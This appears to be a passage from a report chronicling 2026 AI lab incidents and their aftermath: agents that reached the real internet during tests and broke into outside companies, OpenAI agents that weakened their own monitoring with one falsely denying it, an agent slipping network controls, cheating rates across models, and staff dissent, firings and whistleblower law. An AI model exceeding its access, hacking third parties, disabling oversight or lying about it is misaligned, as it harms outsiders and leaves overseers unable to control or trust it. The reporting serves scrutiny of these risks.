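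METR published other work on Anthropic that autumn. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the August report from its internal text alone. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing. In November, METR agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. METR also thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated AI research.

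Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help competitors move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and say where the redactions had affected them.

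## August to December 2026: how Google, Meta and Microsoft responded

The open internet connection in Anthropic's tests had affected other companies too. Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environments, confirmed in September 2026 that the same fault had caused incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) dated the incidents to May and noted that Google was the last of the four to disclose. The Hugging Face breach was a separate event in which OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox by exploiting unknown flaws.

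Constantin argued that one badly configured test environment is a supplier-management problem, whereas four labs losing control of four models would be evidence about the models. That explains the open internet connection but not what each model did with it. Anthropic's reruns had shown that Mythos 5 often carried on despite clear signs that the internet was real.

Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the firm had corrected the error the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*. But Irregular also said it notified the labs in late July. If it found and fixed the fault in May, it waited about two months to tell its clients, but if it found the fault only in July, the connection may have been open all that time.

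### Meta blames the tester

Meta confirmed its incident on 5 August, after Mann reported it in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, citing unnamed sources. One source said that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had broken into a company and changed its internal systems. A Meta spokesperson blamed the model's internet access on a "misconfiguration by Irregular" and said the model had then exploited a security flaw at another company, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026). Irregular said the incident involved no sandbox escape or sophisticated attack.

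It is unclear who first noticed the intrusion. If Meta learned of it from Irregular in late July, it confirmed the incident within about two weeks, which is fairly quick. But a reporter learned of it before Meta confirmed it, so nobody can tell whether Meta would have announced it unprompted.

Meta told the BBC that the tester was at fault, not the model, according to TechSpot's *Meta becomes the third AI giant in two weeks* (2026). Ortutay's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) reported that Meta was still investigating and would publish a report when it finished. Meta had therefore cleared the model before completing its investigation. Anthropic made much the same diagnosis in July and withdrew part of it in September. Meta does not appear to have published its report by early December.

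US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) sent Meta a long list of questions on 7 August and requested answers by 7 September. She asked who at the company can approve running a model with weakened refusals, whether anyone had monitored the tests in real time, and whether the assigned task was solvable. She also asked whether Meta had rerun the model from earlier points in the incident, the method that later led Anthropic to change its view. A written reply to a senator need not be public, so Meta may have sent answers that outsiders have not seen.

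Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* reported that the original Muse Spark had low rates of deception, little tendency towards reward hacking, and lower compliance with requests for cyber misuse than comparable models. But those results cover an earlier version, and a model that refuses to help criminals may still exceed its limits during an authorised attack. Apollo Research also found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model it had previously examined, which makes these good results harder to trust.

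### The rush to launch Muse

Meta does not appear to have announced a pause in testing, training or releases. In early September, about five weeks after confirming the hack, it launched Muse, a personal agent that acts through users' email, calendars and other accounts.

The closest thing to an account of internal disagreement at Meta concerns this launch. According to Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, engineers found several security flaws in the weeks before the launch. Each user's agent runs in its own walled-off virtual computer, and at least one flaw could have let an ordinary user escape it and access sensitive Meta databases. The problem was serious enough to reach Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and security teams worked nights and weekends on repairs.

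An anonymous Meta source told Koebler that managers wanted fixes that would not delay the launch, and that this led to "half-baked protections being rushed out". The source said many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. Meta replied that it was proud of its work to make Muse safe, secure and private.

Internal posts that Koebler saw confirm the scramble but not the complaint about its quality. Three executives wrote on 18 September that the work had begun on 27 August and lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends". Meta launched Muse 11 days after the work began, so some of it probably continued while customers were using the product. Koebler acknowledged that a security push before a big launch is not unusual. The flaws were ones that people could exploit and had no direct connection with Muse Spark's behaviour in May, though the executives cited "heightened awareness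 of agentic safety issues" as one reason for the effort. The episode resembles the 2024 dispute over GPT-4o in that the launch date seems to have been fixed and the safety work had to fit around it.

### Google's reason for not disclosing

Google disclosed its incident on 18 September only because The Wall Street Journal had contacted it. During Irregular's test in May, a Gemini model got into protected systems at three real companies. In one case it guessed passwords until one worked, and in the other two it used login details it had found in a public repository, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Kerns (2026) noted in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that the model reportedly took no information.

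Accounts differ on how long Google had known. *Gemini入侵三家公司，谷歌为何数月后才披露？* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary of the Journal's story, says Irregular notified Google in May, which would make the delay about four months. Irregular said it notified all the affected labs in late July, and The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) also gives the end of July. The later date is more likely because it comes from the firm that sent the notice. Even counting from then, Google took about seven weeks to disclose the incident, during which Anthropic and Meta both acknowledged the same fault.

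Google told the Journal that it had not disclosed the incident because it did not consider it misalignment. It called the episode "mistaken identity", according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026). Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said the model had believed the websites were part of the test, had stopped in all three cases, and had "acted appropriately". She said Google had made sure the three companies knew and had worked with its testing partner on changes to the tests.

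Google has a reasonable case that its incident was milder than the others. Gemini apparently changed nothing, whereas Meta's model reportedly altered another company's systems and one of Anthropic's models deleted an account. The faulty test environment was also public knowledge by September. But Google's comparison of Gemini to ethical hackers who report flaws through companies' reward programmes is weak. Those programmes invite people to look for flaws and set limits on how they do it, and the three affected companies had not invited anyone.

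The claim that Gemini stopped is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Anthropic's research model had also backed off once, but it seldom did so in reruns. Gemini stopped in all three cases, which is more reassuring than stopping once. But if the cases were independent, a model that stops only 37% of the time would still stop in all three about one time in twenty. Reruns would show how reliably Gemini stops much better than the original record can.

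The larger problem with the rule is that if a company discloses an incident only when it judges its model misaligned, its first diagnosis determines whether anyone else can check that diagnosis. Under the same rule, Anthropic could have kept its July incidents private, because it then thought they were mainly an operational failure. Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment, told the Journal that a finding can be worth sharing even if it caused no harm and revealed no wider pattern, and Google's conduct is a good argument for that standard.

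Adkins described changes to the testing process, but Google does not appear to have announced that it stopped any tests, training or releases. The UK's AISI publicly committed to three changes before resuming its riskiest tests: tighter control of internet access, real-time monitoring, and a review of how it designed its evaluations. Google and Meta have not published any similar conditions for themselves.

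### Four models in seven weeks

Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. The first of the four therefore came out around the end of September, within about two weeks of Google confirming the break-ins. Google does not seem to have paused as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the summer.

The two weeks between releases do not show how long each model's safety review took, because a company can test several models at once and use much of the same evidence for closely related ones. The pace does show that whatever review Google carried out after the incident still allowed frequent releases. In September, Google commented publicly on Irregular's procedures and the importance of training models to "act responsibly", but did not say whether or how the incident had changed its own pre-release reviews,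 which its framework leaves to corporate governance bodies.

One of the four models, Gemini 4 Carbon, was at first available only to selected users, and it was still restricted when it took first place in Artificial Analysis's overall ranking on 28 October. Without a stated reason, the restriction is not evidence that Google put safety ahead of its schedule. Google may have been worried about the model's hacking ability, as Anthropic was when it limited Mythos Preview, but companies also limit early access because they are short of computing power or want a few customers to find faults first.

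### Microsoft's draft code and the insider comparison

Microsoft does not appear in Irregular's account of the breaches. In September it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, which ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. THE Journal, an education technology publication, reported that the draft requires a model to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

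This rule addresses the most obvious problem of the summer, when OpenAI's agents and several of Anthropic's models attacked outsiders after failing at their assigned tasks. Getting a model to follow the rule is the hard part. Anthropic released a version of Mythos 5 that had not been trained to accept failure, because employees found it more usable, and Microsoft will face the same temptation. Microsoft had not yet used the draft code in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027, so the code could not have affected any model it released in 2026.

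The code also covers only Microsoft's own models, although some of its products have relied on OpenAI's. Ranking a model's priorities does not determine who at Microsoft can delay a launch. The company has had trouble over who decides before, when it tested GPT-4 in India without the approval of the safety board it shared with OpenAI.

In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or fall under someone else's control, The Next Web reported. He wanted an authorised person to always be able to stop the model in the middle of a task.

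This approach is attractive because nobody has to decide what a model intended before limiting what it can do, just as a bank restricts and records its employees' access without accusing them of theft. Applied to the May tests, it would have made the argument over "misalignment" or "mistaken identity" much less important, because either one would justify a block and a report.

A model differs from an employee in deterrence and scale, because it can't lose a job or go to prison and it can run as hundreds of copies at once. OpenAI struggled to find and shut down such copies after the Hugging Face breach.

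### How released models compare

Outsiders can also compare these companies' models using a public tracker that the security start-up Gray Swan launched in early December. It reports results from Gray Swan's own tests, including how often AI agents cheat across 25 scenarios. The right-hand column below is calculated from the published rates, assuming that each scenario had the same number of runs and so contributed up to 4 percentage points.

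| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating | Fewest scenarios that could produce this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% | 2 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% | 13 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% | 16 |

The gap between the top three and the bottom two is too wide to be explained by Gray Swan's choice of scenarios. Grok 4.7 must have cheated in at least 13 of the 25, so it cheats in a wide range of scenarios. The order of the top three is much less certain. Astra and Fable are 3.3 points apart, and a single scenario can contribute more than that, so replacing one could reverse their order.

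Repeating a scenario many times gives a better estimate of how a model behaves in that scenario, but not in ones the testers left out. If a model misbehaves only in one kind of task, and that kind makes up 5% of real work, a random sample of 25 tasks would miss it about 28% of the time. Testers also tend to choose scenarios that tempt a model, so the rates don't predict behavior in ordinary use. Cheating is also different from attacking a stranger's computer, and a model that rarely cheats could still break into a real company once in many thousands of runs.

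The two Google models differ by almost 55 points, more than Astra and Grok do, so the tracker is not a reliable way to rank companies.

xAI, the company behind Grok, does not appear to have disclosed any incident like those at the other four labs, and Irregular's account does not include it. It may have had no such incident, or used other testers, or not searched its records as Anthropic did. Grok's score gives outsiders a reason to want to know which.

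### What the silence means

No public account describes staff at Google, Microsoft or xAI arguing over whether a security incident should delay a model. The only evidence from Meta is one anonymous source's comments about product flaws. Much more has come out of OpenAI, through emails, resignations and leaks.

Agreement is a poor explanation for the lack of public dissent, at least at Meta, where the source described widespread worry among senior engineers that was unknown outside the company until October. Two signatories of the 2024 "right to warn" letter had ties to Google DeepMind, so concern about these risks is not limited to OpenAI and Anthropic.

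Weaker protection for people who speak up may contribute to the public silence, but the silence is poor evidence of it. Anthropic's anonymous reporting system and OpenAI's hotline both send complaints to people inside the company, so if they work well, fewer employees will need to contact a reporter. Official documents don't help much either. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* describes the governance process behind the release of a related model, but such a description is unlikely to include who objected.

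The best-supported explanation for the lack of public dissent at Google is that the company discloses less. Employees cannot openly dispute the handling of an incident that their company has not announced, and many may not have known about it before the Journal called. OpenAI's warning emails became public only after the Hugging Face breach led reporters to look for them. The silence of Microsoft's staff is easier to explain because the company has no known incident of this kind for them to argue about.

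## July to October 2026: staff letters, resignations and dismissals

In 2026, current and former staff of OpenAI and Anthropic objected to training runs and releases by complaining to managers, safety bodies and directors, talking to independent evaluators, signing open letters, resigning and going to the press.

| Route | What the recipient can do | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Managers and executives | Change the decision | Two OpenAI employees emailed executives about poor monitoring of tests |
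| Internal safety bodies | Advise management, or at Anthropic share the decision | Three dismissed researchers wrote to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group |
| Directors | Overrule management | The same three wrote to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) |
| Outside evaluators | Publish what their agreement allows | An OpenAI researcher was METR's technical contact on the Hugging Face breach |
| Open letter | Governments can legislate, and companies can respond | More than 1,100 employees signed "Pacing the Frontier" |
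| Resignation | Managers can reconsider, but need not | Jacob Coxon left Anthropic |
| Press | Make the dispute public | Reporters saw the emails about monitoring |

Executives and directors can stop a model, but complaints to them are usually private and so easy to set aside, as happened with the emails about monitoring. Public protest is harder to ignore, but most of the people it reaches know little about the model and cannot halt its training.

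### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, employees of several AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated. More than 1,100 people signed, and the total had passed 1,300 by September. The three dismissed researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote in their October letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI.

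The letter's signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, as well as five of Anthropic's seven founders, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. Dario Amodei signed only after publication, perhaps to avoid putting pressure on his employees. The blog's guess was a 30% chance that OpenAI and Anthropic had been behind the letter all along and had let safety groups present it as a grassroots effort.

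The letter asked for coordination because its signers doubted that one company could achieve much by stopping alone. Shakeel Hashim, who edits the AI publication Transformer, understood their reasoning to be that the worry about less careful rivals applies to countries as well as companies, because China could carry on if the United States stopped. He thought the signers wanted work on the terms of a treaty, talks with China, and technology that would let each country check the size of the other's training runs. He also thought the letter was useful before any treaty existed, because if each company is willing to stop only when the others are, it helps for all of them to know that.

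Astral Codex Ten estimated that removing any single company would slow AI progress by less than 10%, and might even speed it up if the company's researchers and computing power moved to the leading project. Nobody has tested this estimate, and it covers only the speed of the whole industry. A lab that pauses alone still prevents accidents involving its own models. OpenAI, for example, could have prevented the Hugging Face breach by stopping one test in June.

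The letter made it easier for staff to argue for a slowdown at work, because their employers had publicly endorsed the idea. The signers did not ask any company to hold back a particular model, so managers had no specific request to accept or refuse. Anthropic and OpenAI had both begun the summer's first pauses a few days before the letter, so it did not cause them.

### One researcher leaves and another joins a board

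Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He had spent three years researching how to train models, mostly at OpenAI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quoted him accusing the companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake for civilisation. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no competitor would be as responsible.

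Coxon worried about what the race would lead to, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead. He did not accuse Anthropic of hiding an incident or breaking a rule, and Mills reported that Coxon had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors.

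He left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from the company's valuation. He still held shares in OpenAI, but they are a poor explanation for his protest because he criticised both companies. Four months is a short time to judge a company, though few people can compare the two labs from the inside.

Two Anthropic employees publicly agreed with much of what he wrote. Evan Hubinger, who led the company's alignment science work, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who led another research team there at the time, was also replying to Coxon when he made his remark about senior employees being the most worried. Nolan compared Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher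 put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5%, or 10% when asked about losing control of AI. Hubinger was more pessimistic than the comparison suggests, because the survey's questions set no ten-year limit.

The day after Coxon's announcement, Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its SSC. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He cautioned that these estimates were subjective and did not come from a precise model. Taken literally, they imply a risk of about 6% in each of the second and third years if the first passes safely.

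Christiano gave two reasons for alarm. The first was that companies may soon automate AI research entirely, and each improvement would then produce more and better automated researchers. He thought this might bring more progress in six months than the previous nine years had. The second was that reinforcement learning trains agents to maximize reward, which could motivate them to seize resources, undermine human control and hide what they had done. He considered the recent incidents evidence that this danger was no longer just theoretical.

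Christiano agreed with the signers of the July letter that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take domestic and international coordination. But he wrote that developers have "a lot of power to unilaterally improve the situation", including by slowing down. He declined to endorse or criticise OpenAI's own practices, and asked people to judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Coxon had decided to leave the industry, but Christiano expected to do more good from inside. Unlike most employees, he would have a vote on the committee that can stop a release.

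His appointment also raised a question about conflicts of interest. A contributor to 凤凰网 wrote that Christiano ran the Commerce Department centre that tests AI models and would keep his government post while serving on the board. Other accounts have not confirmed this, and he does not mention a government job in his statement. If the report is true, he might be lenient toward OpenAI. He could also learn confidential details about other companies' models through his government work, which would give those companies reason to tell the government less while he sat on a competitor's board. He could reduce the conflict by staying out of government work on OpenAI and its rivals, but that would leave him with little model testing to do.

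### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

Korbak was the technical contact for METR during its review of the breach. He had also been investigating why models like Astra revealed less in their written reasoning. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, studied misalignment and was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. Wang, a programme manager, helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The three wrote that she had also coined "pacing" in the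 sense the July letter made popular.

Their dismissal recalled OpenAI's firing of Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in spring 2024 for alleged leaks (The Decoder, *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*).

OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October, after they had published their letter, the company wrote that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). A spokesperson told TechCrunch that there had been a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), a digest of press coverage, quotes an internal memo in which a research leader praised the three for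 their contributions to safety and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

The researchers described three separate cases. Korbak said OpenAI told him in a meeting, but never in writing, that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The head of safety said the company no longer trusted Korbak, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

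Wang said OpenAI told her she was fired for accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and she asked IT to remove it once she no longer needed it. IT did not, and the executive's messages kept appearing in her inbox with her own. When she opened a sensitive one by mistake, she said, she told the executive within minutes.

Balesni had been discussing the monitoring commitments with people outside the company. The letter says he kept his managers informed, coordinated with directors and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

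All three denied being the source for The Information's 1 September article about a secret technique behind Astra that might make models harder to monitor. They pointed out that the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They had heard rumours that one of them had shared a memo written for the board, but said OpenAI had never put this allegation to them.

### Weighing the two accounts

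OpenAI's denial of retaliation is plausible when it comes to public statements. The three had all posted in September about safety or the need for pacing, but the company had endorsed the July letter and hundreds of its employees had signed it. If OpenAI wanted to punish people for calling for a slowdown, it had many others to choose from. This is much weaker evidence on whether OpenAI objected to close contact with outside evaluators, which is what Korbak says he was fired for.

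OpenAI has not said publicly which policies the three broke or what information they mishandled. It may have good reasons to withhold some of this, since employers often avoid discussing individual staff and describing a secret can expose it again. But it could name a policy without revealing secrets, and could have given each of the three the reasons in writing.

The researchers' account is also incomplete, because they have not published the messages at issue. Their letter is carefully worded. They wrote that "at no point do we believe" they went beyond their jobs, and that Korbak "made every effort" to follow policies that the company was still developing during the investigation. Neither statement rules out that he broke a rule by accident or misjudged one. The agreement with METR was narrow, and a contact could easily have gone beyond it by answering a reasonable question too fully.

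Both sides may therefore be describing much of the same conduct. Korbak could have believed he was allowed to share something, and OpenAI's investigators could have later decided he was not. If so, the important question is whether the rule was clear at the time. OpenAI said its policies were clear, but the researchers wrote that conduct considered normal in September had become grounds for dismissal.

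Wang's case fits neither side's general description very well. If her account is right, the IT department was mainly at fault for not removing old email access, and dismissal was a harsh response to a mistake she reported herself. But the reason OpenAI gave her was unrelated to talking to outside safety groups, so her dismissal only weakly supports her warning that colleagues who work closely with such groups "could be next". OpenAI may have had further evidence against her, since its spokesperson referred to a pattern.

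Parts of both accounts could be checked without publishing confidential material. The directors Balesni says he consulted could confirm whether he did. An independent lawyer could compare Korbak's messages with the METR agreement and the policies in force on the day he sent them. Bot Mutiny found no report that any outside review had tested either account.

### What the three asked for

The researchers addressed their letter of 8 October to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that the dismissals, and what OpenAI had said about them, had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They added that staff who could not tell what the three had done wrong would have to guess what was allowed.

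Their only evidence for this fear is what colleagues told them or what they inferred, and the people still talking to them were probably sympathetic. The fear is still plausible, because a safety researcher who sees OpenAI's contact with METR escorted from the building, without knowing exactly why, has good reason to answer the next evaluator's questions more cautiously.

The researchers made three recommendations. First, they asked OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside auditors within the company, and not to use the dismissals as a pretext for ending its work with METR or narrowing METR's access. Sam Altman had publicly committed on 12 September to giving independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Second, they asked OpenAI to stop pursuing developments that make models harder to monitor while it relies on monitoring for safety. Third, they asked it to publicly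 reaffirm its open culture and set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

According to the internal memo, OpenAI agreed with these recommendations. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported the company's assurance that it had not abandoned its safety commitment. The first and third recommendations are easy to agree with until someone asks for specific access or a specific rule. When OpenAI released Astra, it left room for some further loss of monitorability. The second recommendation is stricter, because the researchers would allow no further loss while safety still depended on monitoring.

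The SSC does not appear to have replied publicly. Its published powers cover safety and security measures, including whether a model is released, but not dismissals. It still has a direct interest in the dispute because its part-time members depend on staff to tell them what management leaves out. Without ruling on whether the dismissals were justified, the committee could ask to see the investigation's findings and tell employees whether they may bring concerns to it directly.

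### Dissent as a safety mechanism

Korbak and colleagues described the freedom to work with outside experts without fear as "itself an essential safety mechanism". The events of the summer give this view some support. The employees who emailed executives about monitoring had identified a real gap months before the breach. METR and Redwood, with help from OpenAI staff, found a motive for the attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI had played down in its own account.

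But the emails also show that a warning achieves little unless someone with the authority to stop the test acts on it. Open dissent can reveal a danger, but it also produces false alarms, because employees may see only part of the evidence or be overconfident. If a lab halted work at every objection, each employee would have a veto, which nobody in this dispute has proposed.

Labs also have secrets worth keeping for safety. Details of an unrepaired sandbox flaw would help an attacker, and a description of how a monitor works might too. Information about a new training method could help a less careful competitor build the same model. A well-meaning employee who decides alone what to send outside can misjudge these risks, and the company cannot take the information back. OpenAI is right that it needs to trust the people who handle such material.

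These needs conflict less than they seem to. An employee can report that nobody is monitoring a test without explaining how to escape from it. For cases where an evaluator needs the technical details, the company can decide in advance who may receive them, in what form, and who will quickly settle doubtful cases. If the letter describes it accurately, Balesni's practice of removing sensitive details is the kind of precaution such a rule would require.

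The hardest cases are those in which an employee cannot give a warning without revealing a company secret. If a new design makes a model's reasoning unreadable, outsiders cannot judge the danger without learning something about the design. The September leak was about such a design. Neither the company nor a single employee should decide such a case alone, because the company gains from keeping the information private and the employee may not know what a competitor could do with it. A committee like the SSC is better placed to decide, if employees can reach it without going through the managers they are complaining about.

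### What whistleblower law covers

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, protects some of this conduct. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team may not be covered. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the Act.

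The law also protects a report only if it goes to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and inform officers and directors at least quarterly. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

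These protections probably don't cover Korbak's conversations with METR, because METR is a private nonprofit, not a government authority. Balesni's discussions with executives are more likely to be covered, but he would have to show that he had reported a specific catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act. A general worry that models are becoming harder to monitor might not be enough. The protections would not cover Coxon's public post or giving internal emails to a newspaper.

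Other laws fill some of the gaps. California protects employees in any industry who report suspected lawbreaking to the government or to a superior. Under federal securities rules, companies may not stop staff from reporting possible violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which could matter if a lab misleads investors about the dangers of its models. Neither is much help to an employee worried about something dangerous but legal.

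European law goes further in that the EU's whistleblower directive protects some public disclosures, for instance when earlier reports have brought no adequate response or the public faces imminent danger. The directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Signers of the 2024 "right to warn" letter wanted similar protection from their employers. But the directive covers only reports of breaches of EU law, and its protection depends on member states' national laws, so it probably does little for researchers in San Francisco.

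## October to December 2026: whether the strongest models should be released at all

During the summer, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic argued mostly about when to resume training and when to launch the next model. By November, some doubted that the strongest models should ever go on sale. OpenAI's disclosures helped keep the argument going after the company released Astra.

### Nineteen cases and a late warning

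By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In September it still had no formal policy for reporting such incidents. It has since adopted one that lets any employee propose a case for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group makes the decision when staff disagree, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI also searches for cases itself, so the total depends partly on how hard it looks. A lab that has published no cases may have searched less.

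One case caused a diplomatic problem. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Better monitoring would fix the delay if OpenAI took months to notice the breach, but not if it noticed early and told the government late.

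On 20 October OpenAI described two more recent cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that the company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. These cases matter to the release debate because a company that uses a powerful model, even privately, relies on monitoring to catch what its tests missed.

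OpenAI had also stopped training for a second time, after an agent practising a search task got through a gap in the network controls on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In the summer, weeks had passed between the first signs and the shutdown. Stopping the work in September still took two and a half hours, although OpenAI had announced in August that staff would have 30 minutes to either rule out a false alarm or pause the work. The company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it found the cause and added barriers.

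### What two dozen sources can establish

In *AI employees sound alarm*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources described the internal debates and said the models had become difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Several employees thought executives no longer understood how severe the risks were, and some feared that managers would choose profit over safety. One researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

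This many sources make it very unlikely that one aggrieved employee invented the dispute, but they are much weaker evidence that "many" staff share the doubts. Some of the sources worked outside the two companies, and two dozen people would equal only about 6% of the 394 OpenAI employees who signed the July letter on pacing. Colleagues also repeat one another's impressions, so the accounts may rest on fewer first-hand observations.

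The claim that the companies hold much stronger models than they sell has better support than the claim that nobody can contain such models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, examined figures that OpenAI had published two days before the Axios report and saw a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, with a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. On containment, September's escape shows that OpenAI's barriers still had gaps, but also that its monitors could catch a model using one.

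OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt its own interests. For example, the spokesperson said, Anthropic had delayed pre-training of a recent model to allow more security work. Neither company denied that some of its staff had these doubts.

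Pre-training is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. Delaying it has an advantage over delaying a launch, because there are no weights to steal before training begins. Anthropic did not name the delayed model or say how long the delay lasted, so outsiders cannot compare what it gave up with what OpenAI gave up in its pauses.

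Meanwhile OpenAI continued to release models. It had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September, but by November the public could use its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Brockman and the cybersecurity business

In November another report, The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety*, predicted a conflict at OpenAI over which products to sell. It described the company's president, Greg Brockman, telling Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, in August that her time there was ending. Dresser, formerly the head of the messaging company Slack, had held the job for eight months. In the same month, OpenAI slowed Astra's development because of the model's hacking ability.

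That ability also has commercial value. On 5 November OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work. Such a model is useful to defenders, but as it gets better at finding flaws, customers will pay more for it and it can do more damage if it exceeds its instructions or somebody misuses it.

Employees had told The New York Times that Brockman and the chief information security officer made most of OpenAI's day-to-day security decisions. If they still do, one executive is responsible both for expanding the cybersecurity business and for many of the controls on it. A company can manage such a conflict by giving someone else the power to refuse a launch. At OpenAI, that would be the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

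### Release, restrict, keep or stop

The companies have roughly four options for a model that worries their staff. They can release it generally, offer it through narrow products or to selected users, keep it for internal use, or stop training models like it.

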